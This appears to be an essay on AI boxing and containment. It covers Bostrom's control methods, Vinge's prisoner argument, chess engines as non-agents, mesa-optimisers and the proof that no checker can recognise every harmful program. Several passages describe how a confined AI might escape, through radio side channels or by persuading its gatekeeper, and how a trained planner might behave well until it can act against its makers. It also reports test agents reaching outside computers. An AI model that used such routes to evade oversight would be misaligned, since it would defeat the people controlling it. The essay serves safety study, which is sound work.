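# Boxing AI systems: why a sandbox might fail, and why an ordinary algorithm with unknown outputs is not considered dangerous

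## What it means to box an AI, and the question about unknown outputs

AI boxing is the practice of running an AI system while limiting what it can sense, do or communicate outside a chosen space. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate, describes a powerful AI cut off from the world "save for limited communication with its human liaison". Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, defines boxing as restricting the system's means of influencing the world. A box can be physical, or it can be a sandbox, which is a box made of software. A web browser runs a page's code in a sandbox, so the page can draw a menu but cannot read the files on the disk. Researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether any box would hold a very capable AI. The argument was hypothetical until 2026, when AI agents under test reached computers outside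 their test environments.

One objection holds that this worry is confused because an AI is an algorithm, and people run algorithms to get outputs they don't already know. Someone who types 4,817 × 9,263 into a calculator, for example, does not know the answer. If unknown outputs were dangerous, every computer would be dangerous. By this reasoning, a sealed computer running an intelligent program should be no more dangerous than one running a simple program.

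The objection is nearly as old as AI research. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular view that a machine can only produce what someone has put into it. He cited an IBM checkers program that reweighed the features of a position by looking back over past games, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program, replied in the same journal that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

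### Three things that can be unknown

The phrase "unknown output" conflates at least three kinds of ignorance. People may not know which answer a program will give, what range of answers it could give, or what else it does while running.

The calculator's user doesn't know the answer, but knows it will be a number that fits on the display. The display is the calculator's output channel, the route by which its makers intend it to affect the outside world. Its other effects, such as draining the battery a little and giving off faint radio noise, are side effects. Nobody has measured them for this particular sum, so they are unknown too, but they are tiny, and nothing in the calculator selects an answer because of them.

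The range of a program's possible outputs deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A checkers program returns a legal move, but a program that returns text can in principle return any text, including working computer code or a letter that persuades its reader to do something. Knowing that the range is exactly all strings up to a certain length doesn't show that the outputs are safe.

Ordinary software can cause damage outside its output channel, such as when a bug fills a disk or brings down a payroll system. But a bug does not adapt when somebody tries to fix it, and people can usually notice and contain the damage. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this kind of passive damage from the problem of an agent that works against the cleanup. The paper's example of passive damage is nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not act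 to prevent its removal.

Wiener was already worried about more than surprising moves. He feared "undesired consequences outside the frame of the strategy of the game", arriving before the operators could learn that they ought to switch the machine off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its every output is a bottle, as expected, but the owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

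### Objectives, world models and plans

When we don't know what answer a program will give, whether we can still predict its other effects depends mostly on how the program chooses. Its objective is the rule it uses to score the options it considers. A satnav, for example, scores routes by travel time. A narrow-target computation scores candidate answers by a fixed test that does not refer to their effects on the world. A program looking for a factor of 8,633 tries each number from 2 upward and stops at 89, the first that divides it without a remainder. The result of the test does not depend on whether 89 helps or harms anyone, and a faster computer would only find the same answer sooner.

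A planning agent uses a world model, its internal representation of its surroundings, to predict the consequences of actions, and chooses actions based on those predictions. A satnav's road map is a limited example of a world model. Carlsmith's example of planning is a person who wants to be in New York and therefore buys a ticket, double-checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. Thermostats do not plan in this sense.

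What a system can plan depends heavily on what its model of the world covers. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a planner, but its model covers only the board. It can't represent a power cable or a person with a hand on the switch, so its plans can't involve them. To pass his test for systems with broader models, a system must have a model that can be used to answer "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and it must use that same model to make its own plans. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, but doesn't choose its words to bring about some outcome, is not an agentic planner on Carlsmith's definition.

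A system that passes both halves can have instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else, as a student takes an evening job to pay the rent. More computing power would help with many objectives, including some unrelated to computers. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes such goals quite well, though he meant it as reassurance. He assumed that whatever a machine derived from its instructions would still be, indirectly, what the programmer intended. The later worry is that a capable planner could follow its rules exactly and still derive steps that its programmer never imagined and would have forbidden.

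### Limiting what a system can do

Most of the vocabulary for controlling such a system comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divides the methods into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Locking a medicine cabinet to keep a child out is like capability control, while motivation selection is like making sure the child has no interest in the medicine. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reprints Bostrom's summary table, which lists four kinds of capability control: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

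According to the table, a boxed system "can affect the external world only through some restricted preapproved channel". Danaher (2014), in a commentary for the IEET, describes Bostrom's two kinds of box. A physical box is a sealed container without robot arms or similar devices. An informational box restricts what flows in and out, and in the extreme case lets the AI answer only "yes" or "no" on a teletype. Side effects are a weakness of physical boxes. For example, processors can emit radio waves, and an AI that learned to control those emissions might use them to operate other devices, so the container would need to be a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio. Danaher asks how many of his readers had thought of radio before he mentioned it, which matters because a designer can only block the routes that somebody has thought of.

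Incentive methods leave the AI able to misbehave but arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. In Bostrom's example, an AI values nothing but certain secret strings of digits, or tokens, which its keepers hand over one at a time and can destroy. The first token gives the AI 99 percent of all the utility it can ever have, the next gives 99 percent of the remainder, and so on. Suppose that defecting carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, while cooperating carries a risk below 1 percent. By defecting, the AI then gives up, on average, about 1 percent of all the utility it still has to gain. All the later tokens together provide only 1 percent, and a cooperative AI can expect to collect most of that anyway, so even a brilliant long-term plot isn't worth the risk. This reasoning holds only if the AI trusts the people who hold the tokens. If it fears that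 they will make a mistake or lose their jobs, it has a reason to take precautions. Danaher finds it odd to classify this method as capability control, and he has a point, since it depends entirely on the AI's goals.

Stunting an AI means giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Bostrom sees a dilemma in this, since an AI stunted enough to be safe may be no more capable than ordinary software, while one stunted less may overcome its limits. Even a system that sees only facts about peptide chemistry could infer a good deal about the world they came from.

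Tripwires are tests, possibly hidden from the AI, coupled to a mechanism that shuts it down. They can monitor its behaviour (such as an attempt at radio contact), its abilities, or its internal processing. One weakness is that developers may lose patience with a tripwire that keeps stopping their project.

Bostrom's table lists four kinds of motivation selection. Designers can write the goals or rules in directly, keep the system's ambitions small, specify a procedure for the system to find the right values, or start with a system that has decent motives and make it smarter. The two families overlap, and some proposals deliberately belong to both. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an inner sandbox that its builders make somewhat weak, so that an AI with nearly dangerous capabilities could break out and thereby trigger a quick shutdown.

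The science writer Brian Clegg, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, thought that Bostrom had neglected the obvious remedy of pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, in effect reply that containment is how we make sure that remedy still works, by preventing the AI from tampering with its environment and ensuring that testers can trust what they observe. The notes also contain the opposite complaint, that capability controls such as boxes, stunting and tripwires only delay the problem, because someone less careful will eventually build an AI without them. The same three researchers largely accept this in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), where they describe containment as a tool for testing and developing AI with more robust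 safety properties, a more modest aim than holding a superintelligence forever and a much easier one to defend.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that the first machine to surpass human intellect would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not elaborate on that condition.

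Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes a box in detail, though one for nanomachines. Drexler imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors surround the space, and any breach sets off a charge that destroys the contents. The design lets out information but not dangerous devices. Drexler thought that simple self-copying machines would be easy to contain because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape, but neither reason holds for a system that can plan.

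Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credits Drexler with the corresponding proposal for AI, that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that two years inside are about one minute outside. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely produce "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also rejected building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build the less restricted version.

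### Two doubts and three questions

Vinge's prisoner gets out without using force, and LessWrong's definition accordingly lists two separate challenges: keeping the system from acting on the world, and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out.

A boxed AI might act on the world through side effects or overlooked routes such as radio. This risk can't be removed completely, because a box that let nothing out would be useless. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". If the AI can give a wide range of answers, it might also persuade its gatekeeper, the person who talks to it and could release it. Role-plays with human players have given this concern some support. Armstrong accepts that a box alone would not make a superintelligent AI safe, but still thinks one is worth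 building, since a good box closes off every way out except talking.

The only thing the calculator's user cannot do is predict a particular answer, and neither doubt is about that. For any program, from a calculator to a planning agent, it helps to ask how it scores its options and whether that score depends on anything outside the computation. It also helps to ask whether the program could use its own hardware and surroundings to get a better score, and which ways of doing so the box blocks.

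## A chess engine: a search whose moves nobody can predict

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Engines overtook the best human players years ago and are still improving. Stockfish is a free engine, and in its developers' tests, version 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 18. Even its programmers can't predict its move in a difficult position. It looks ahead and works against an opponent far better than humans do, yet people run it on ordinary laptops without special precautions.

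### How an engine picks a move

The basic method is older than any computer that could play a full game. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) reduced a position to five facts: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. A program can use these facts to work out every legal move and the position each one leads to.

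In principle, the program could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 lines, and a 40-move game gives 10^120. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon offered a rough scoring formula as an illustration.

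White gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It loses half a point for each weak pawn, such as one stuck behind another pawn of its own colour, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move it has. The program scores Black the same way and subtracts Black's total from White's.

Suppose White is a rook ahead but has two more weak pawns and ten fewer legal moves than Black, with everything else equal. The score is 5 − 1 − 1, or +3. The formula accounts for checkmate by valuing the king at 200 points, which outweighs everything else on the board.

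The formula gives misleading scores in the middle of an exchange. When White captures a queen, White is briefly a queen ahead, even if Black will recapture on the next move. So the program lists White's legal moves and Black's replies to each, scores the resulting positions, and assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. It then plays the move that leaves the highest score after Black's best reply. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first. Looking two moves ahead for each side means scoring about 30^4 positions, or 810,000.

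Stockfish follows the same outline, though it skips most of the unpromising lines and gets its scores from a small neural network instead of a handwritten formula. The developers of Stockfish 18 could train such networks on more than 100 billion positions that another engine, Lc0, had evaluated. Nobody can read the resulting network the way one can read Shannon's formula, but both take a chess position and return a number.

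This procedure doesn't include the computer, its power supply or the opponent's mood. It represents the opponent only as a rule for picking the lowest score. In a timed game the engine reads a clock to decide when to stop searching, but the time left doesn't change the score of a position. Extra computing power would help it win, and according to the release notes for Stockfish 17.1, users can give it as many processor threads as their system can handle. But the engine can't try to get more threads, because its search compares only legal chess moves, and none of them adds a thread.

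*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, an essay about the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, points out that Deep Blue could win a chess game but couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. The essay treats these limits as a lack of intelligence, but they are also the main reason nobody needed to box the machine.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A weaker player can't always predict a chess champion's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. Yet most people would bet on the champion against an ordinary grandmaster. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses Kasparov to show that such a bet is a real prediction even though it doesn't specify any moves. Someone who bets on Kasparov predicts that the final position will be one of the many in which he has won. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport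 through a strange city, where the passenger can't guess a single turn but confidently expects to arrive.

One reader replied that a pinball's path is just as hard to predict, yet the ball also reliably ends up in the hole. Another pointed out that you can work out where the ball will end up from the odds of each bounce, without thinking about any goal, whereas to predict the result of Kasparov's game you have to know that he is trying to win. A third saw nothing mysterious here, because a thermostat set to 20°C also lets us predict the temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. That seems right to me about thermostats, but it doesn't explain how we know what a more complicated system is aiming at.

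We know what a chess engine is aiming for because somebody wrote the aim down. The prediction that Stockfish will win covers only the game, not what else the program might do, such as fill up the laptop's memory. We expect no surprises there because of how the search works, not because we know the engine is good at chess.

An engine running on a single thread with a fixed search depth also always gives the same move in the same position, which Shannon calls a "pure" strategy. Anyone with a second copy can therefore find out what the engine will play by running it, just as anyone can find out the calculator's answer by doing the multiplication.

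### Counting the possible outputs

We can calculate the most information an engine could communicate through its moves. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can single out one of 2^n possibilities. An average position has about 35 legal moves, by a common estimate, so each move carries at most log₂ 35, or about 5 bits. Over 40 moves, that is about 200 bits. Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves gives almost the same total.

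A page of prose carries about 15 times as much information as the engine's moves in a whole game. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and from their success he estimated that printed English carries about 1 bit per character. A language model gives a similar figure. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a model over 925 stories from Reddit and recorded the probability it gave to each successive token (a word or a piece of one). The stories carried 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. A token covers three or four characters, so this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters carries about 3,000 bits.

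One bit per character is a round figure. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text from the web keeps getting more predictable as a model reads more of it, up to at least 10,000 characters, while poetry stays harder to predict. The comparison with chess also somewhat understates the difference, because the 200 bits are a maximum, which an engine could reach only by playing terrible moves as often as good ones, while the 3,000 bits describe ordinary English. The maximum for the same page, if a program could print any string of letters and spaces, is about 14,000 bits.

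Danger depends on which outputs are possible and what each one causes outside the program, so none of these numbers measures it alone. A single bit is enough to launch a missile if somebody has connected it to one. Two hundred bits could hold a strong password or a couple of lines of English. When the engine chooses a chess move, the laptop draws a piece on a different square. If an engineer connected the same 35 options to the valves of a chemical plant, the engine would need a box, even though its outputs would carry exactly as much information as before.

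An engine's moves could in principle carry a hidden message, though the engine would play somewhat worse. But either its designer would have to put the message there, or the engine would have to be a very different program, one that modeled a reader and had some reason to communicate with them.

### Is the engine an agent?

So far the argument has relied on reading the program. For systems that are harder to read, an experimental test would help, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes one. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

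The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, so its chance is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

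The experimenter then changes the world and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

| Chance of going where intended (p) | Chance that cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

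In the third row, the ice usually sends the mouse the opposite way from its choice, so it should choose left to slip right. A mouse that makes this switch is responding to what its choice leads to, unlike one that always turns right, however much cheese that one gets in the first row.

The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from the means it uses to reach it. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by delivering it at random. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. Its position mattered only as a means to the cheese, so reaching the right-hand square was an instrumental goal in the sense used earlier.

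What happens when we apply this to a chess engine? Suppose the rules change so that a pawn reaching the far side becomes a knight instead of a queen, and someone edits the part of the program that lists legal moves. The same search will now choose different moves, without anybody working out which ones. With respect to the rules of chess, the engine adapts as the mouse does. (One could object that editing the program replaces the engine instead of informing it. I don't think much hangs on this.)

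Suppose someone rigs the laptop so that the engine gets twice as many processor threads for the rest of the game if it moves a knight in its first five moves. An early knight move would then improve the engine's chances of winning. But the engine won't play such moves more often, even after 1,000 games, because nothing in its search represents the rigging. A planning agent whose world model included the laptop could discover the rigging and use it.

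### Counting the process that made it

The test's result isn't final, even in this example. The engine by itself doesn't adapt to the rigging, but the engine together with the process that made it would. Stockfish's developers try out new versions by playing them against old ones. If they ran those games on rigged computers, versions that happened to bring out a knight early would win more, and the developers would keep them. After enough rounds, the engine would tend to move its knights early, and possibly nobody would know why.

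Kenton and colleagues raise this difficulty with the example of a thermostat. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, an existing thermostat keeps working as before and makes a cold room colder, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the swap would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Similarly, most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, have a fixed policy once training ends. That policy generally fails the test, while the training process passes it. Kenton and colleagues think we often need to include the training process to detect goal-directed behaviour.

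The two verdicts point to different risks for boxing. A habit that a program acquired through testing works only while conditions resemble the tests. The engine will keep moving its knights after the rigging is removed, even though the moves no longer gain it anything. A system that plans can notice the change and look for another way to reach its goal. So it is worth asking both what a finished program can adapt to and what its makers' tests might have rewarded by accident, particularly when the tests run on physical hardware, as they did for some evolved circuits.

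A program can also be connected to the world through how its makers obtained its score. Kenton and colleagues describe a proposed system that would recommend online content based on the clicks a model of the user predicts, not on real clicks, so it would apparently have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers built the model from past data about users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. By the causal test, the system may then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Stockfish's network also learned from data, but the data were evaluations of chess positions, so it learned about chess.

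Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing where to draw its boundary and what counts as the source of its actions, as a meaningful goal, and as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of outputting 20°. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

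The objection matters less for containment, because someone designing a box can choose the frame: the program as it runs today, and its effects on everything outside its output channel. Whether the engine is an agent then has a definite answer, just as a car has a definite speed relative to the road. The engine isn't an agent in that frame, even though it is one in a frame that contains only the board. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition on that of Kenton and colleagues, also requires an agent to be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. A chess engine can do that only for chess moves.

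### Trying things out on a map

Chess engines also illustrate that people use the word "optimisation" for two different things, which Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls selection and control. A selection process, such as a search for a good bridge shape, generates candidates, gets feedback on each one and outputs the best. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try many flights and keep the best, so it has to steer using sensor readings during the flight, and each turn affects which turns are available later.

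A thermostat is a simple controller. Demski thinks of a plant as something like a very complicated one, which gets a lot done without any obvious place where it stores a target. A chess program is a controller over the course of a real game, because it can't take back a move. But it chooses each move by selection, trying out a huge number of possibilities that it never plays. Demski describes this use of selection as the best way we know to build powerful controllers.

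Demski explains the difference in terms of map and territory. The engine's search can find only what looks best in its model, whereas the game depends on what really happens. A commuter looking for the fastest way to work, for example, can drive a different route each morning and time it, or she can compare the routes on a map. She might use the same procedure either way, keeping the best route so far and replacing it whenever she finds a faster one. But each trial on the road burns petrol and might end in an accident, while a bad route on the map wastes only the time she spends looking at it.

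Making the map takes work, but she can then reuse it for any number of journeys. The map can also be wrong, and a search on it will not reveal that a road is flooded if the flood isn't marked. Because a search in the territory uses the roads themselves, it avoids that kind of error and can also find things no mapmaker thought to include, such as a gap in a fence.

The engine searches only chess positions. It may simulate giving up its queen a million times before choosing a move, and this harms nobody. The search can't find a flaw in the sandbox, because it considers only what the rules of chess define. It does run on a physical processor, which has side effects like any other, but the engine doesn't use them to score its options.

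The engine therefore doesn't fit neatly into either of the two categories introduced earlier. It chooses actions by their predicted consequences, as a planning agent does, but as with AlphaGo, the consequences it considers are all on the board. With respect to the rest of the world, it is a narrow-target computation. So it is a poor argument to call a system safe because it only does search, or dangerous because it plans, without considering what its plans can be about.

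### Large output spaces that contain harmful things

Some people who write about AI alignment would instead call a search dangerous when its set of possible outputs is very large and includes harmful ones. This explains why a chess engine is safe and why a program that writes text might not be. If every possible output is harmless, the output channel is harmless too, whatever happens inside the program.

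But the criterion can't be enough by itself. A program that printed 3,000 random letters and spaces could produce any harmful page of that length. Because it doesn't select for harmful or even readable text, it would almost never produce a readable page. There are 27^3,000 possible strings of that length, or about 10^4,294, and only about 10^903 of them look like ordinary English, assuming English carries 1 bit of information per character.

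A large output space is dangerous only if something outside the program acts on the harmful outputs and the search favours them. A program that scores letters by how likely the reader is to agree to a request may give threats and lies high scores because they work, even though it isn't looking for harmful letters. A search for the factors of a very large number also covers an enormous space, but its test doesn't favour harmful answers.

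A related argument is that most successful plans for very hard real-world tasks, such as curing cancer, might include instrumental goals such as getting money, influence or computing power. A search for plans that work would then tend to return plans of that kind, whoever runs the search. The argument doesn't apply to Stockfish when the task is beating a grandmaster at chess, because its plans consist entirely of chess moves.

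The argument doesn't fail for every system that plays chess. If a general AI given the same task can type commands into a computer and knows that its opponent is a program on the same machine, interfering with that program may look like a better way to win than any opening. This AI has the same goal as the chess engine, but it has a different list of options and a different model for predicting their results. The argument therefore requires a task that is entangled with the rest of the world, or at least a system that is free to treat it that way. Nobody knows exactly how hard or entangled a task must be before the worry applies.

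### Searches that find planners

The harder objection is that a harmless search might find something dangerous. If the search's candidates are computer programs, one of them could be a planner.

Training a neural network is a search of this kind. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers and tests the result, and each setting of the numbers is in effect a different program. Alignment researchers call a program a mesa-optimiser if a search like this produced it and it runs a search of its own. Under the definition that Demski quotes, the program must look for options that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap isn't a mesa-optimiser because it doesn't search for anything, even though people selected its shape to keep water in a bottle.

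This becomes a problem only if several conditions hold. The space must contain programs that plan, and the search must be powerful enough to find one. Planning must also do better on the test than a collection of simpler rules of about the same size. The planner must have an objective that differs from the test and a world model that covers more than the test. Otherwise, the planner would just be an efficient way to get what the designers wanted.

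Stockfish's network is itself the product of such a search, so the objection applies to it in principle. But the network only has to estimate, very quickly, how good a chess position is, and the rest of the engine looks ahead. Even if the network had learned to look ahead a little, it was trained on chess positions, which would have taught it nothing about laptops. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on text that describes computers, people and the companies that build AI, and modeling them can make some of that text easier to predict.

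Demski thinks the definition may also be too narrow. It excludes controllers, which could push hard towards some result without searching internally, much as a plant does. Such a system might be badly misaligned, but it would be less likely to plan to behave well until the right moment and then act against its makers. A box designed only to catch that kind of deception could miss such a system.

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case involving the universal prior, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible computer program. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. The method discards the programs that fail to reproduce the data seen so far, then combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. The test for keeping a program is extremely narrow, since the program only has to match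 the data.

But some short programs simulate universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these and work out that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for part of their universe to reproduce the data perfectly until a decision they cared about came up, and then change the prediction.

This argument depends on many assumptions. The beings would have to exist, want to influence us, and guess correctly which data we are predicting. Their universe's laws, together with instructions for finding the right place in it, would have to fit into a program about as short as the programs that explain the same data without them. Most importantly, someone would need unlimited computing power, because no real computer can run the universal prior. Any practical version has to limit how long each program may run, and simulating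 a universe is an extremely slow way to make predictions.

The argument still identifies a way that searching through programs differs from searching through chess moves. A chess engine can examine a billion moves without any of them doing anything, and the same is true of the numbers in a search for factors. But the usual way to test a program is to run it, so if the search reaches a program that plans, that program will be running during the test, before anyone has chosen it as the answer.

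## The proof that no program can recognise every harmful program

Checking a program's code for harmful behaviour before running it would be safer than running it to find out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no checker can do this correctly for every program. The proof is sound, but it concerns checkers rather than boxes, and it applies to payroll software as much as to AI. It does not show that nobody can make a complex AI safe, although many popular accounts took the paper to mean that.

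### The halting problem

A program that adds up a column of figures stops at the end of the column, and a program that counts upward without limit never stops. For some programs, nobody knows whether they stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes. If the program is written to stop when it finds one, it will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture was still open in November 2026, so nobody could say whether this very short program would ever stop.

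The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and works out, in a finite time, whether the program would stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

Suppose there were a program, the halting checker, that could always tell whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses the halting checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary loops forever if the checker's answer is that the program would stop, and stops if the answer is that it would run forever.

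When Contrary is given its own code, it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

We can't always find out whether a program stops by running it. If it stops, we have our answer, but a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

### From halting to harm

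Alfonseca and colleagues consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. The harming problem is to decide, for every R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans. They write a solution as a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE or FALSE. The containment problem adds a second function, Control(R, D), which lets the program run if and only if it would do no harm. Control only decides whether a program runs, based on a forecast of harm, whereas a box in the usual sense limits what a running program can do.

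The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I. HaltHarm runs T on I and, if T finishes, carries out an operation that harms people. Running T does no harm by itself, because the proof treats T as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if and only if T finishes.

A perfect harm-detector, given HaltHarm, would return TRUE if T stops on I and FALSE if T runs forever. It would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So no perfect harm-detector can exist, and Control cannot be computed either.

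If T is the Goldbach search, the detector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether the program is harmful. A detector that worked on every program would also have to settle every other conjecture that a single counterexample could refute.

The proof depends on T being isolated, even though the paper is about the impossibility of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people can contain a superintelligence perfectly while they test it, and ask whether the testers could ever verify that it was safe to let out. Their theorem covers only that question, not whether the box would hold during testing.

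### Why ordinary software isn't a disaster

HaltHarm doesn't need to contain any AI. T can be the Goldbach search, and the harmful operation can be a command that wipes a hospital's records. The proof requires only a language that can express any computation and at least one harmful operation. Ordinary programming languages provide both on a computer connected to anything important.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. We are still confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine-learning systems adapt, but they say that we cannot answer this question with computability theory. The reason a superintelligence is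 more dangerous than a phone app must therefore be something else, such as its goals and its knowledge of its surroundings.

Undecidability causes little trouble in practice, partly because the hard cases are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer and counted a program as unsafe if it ever performed one forbidden operation. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, watching for 8 steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Watching for 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and watching for 128 missed none.

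The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Each ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full time limit correctly predicted its own adversary, while the seven others failed at every time limit. Random programs are not much like real software, so the percentages don't apply to real software, but the contrast between random and adversarial programs probably does.

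The theorem may matter more for AI than for other software, because a planning agent that writes code for a checker to approve might search for code that the checker will misjudge, if approval helped its plans. Ordinary bugs don't involve such a search. The danger then comes from the agent's objective, and the theorem only guarantees that code the checker will misjudge exists.

### Proofs about particular programs

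Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which compares the theorem with a similar fact about mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Researchers have even proved that an entire operating system correctly implements its specification.

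A checker can also be useful if it is allowed to reject any program that it can't prove safe. Linux has one, the eBPF verifier, for small programs that users want to run inside the operating system's core. The containment problem is unsolvable because Control must let a program run *if and only if* it is harmless. If Control doesn't have to approve every harmless program, the problem has solutions, the simplest of which is to reject everything. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice we would have to accept some errors, but these could all be refusals to run harmless programs.

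Every checker that never approves a harmful program also rejects some harmless ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to build such a program. It searches for a proof that the checker would approve it, performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, and otherwise keeps searching. The checker therefore can't approve it, so the program never performs the forbidden operation. A person who trusts the checker can see that the program is harmless.

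Alfonseca and colleagues think we would lose too much by running only programs that we can prove safe. They say that formal proofs are available only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics and climate change, with the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that such an AI doesn't need to execute arbitrary programs to do this work. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. That is a fair answer to the theorem, but it doesn't fit current AI agents, many of which write and run new programs as a normal part of a task. CSER also accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

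### Yampolskiy's claim that AI is uncontainable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the most use of the theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list "uncontainability" among the proven results, but conclude only that such theorems rule out 100 percent guarantees. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy calls powerful AI systems uncontainable and quotes the proof of Alfonseca and colleagues in support, but he introduces it by saying that they succeed "only for arbitrary programs".

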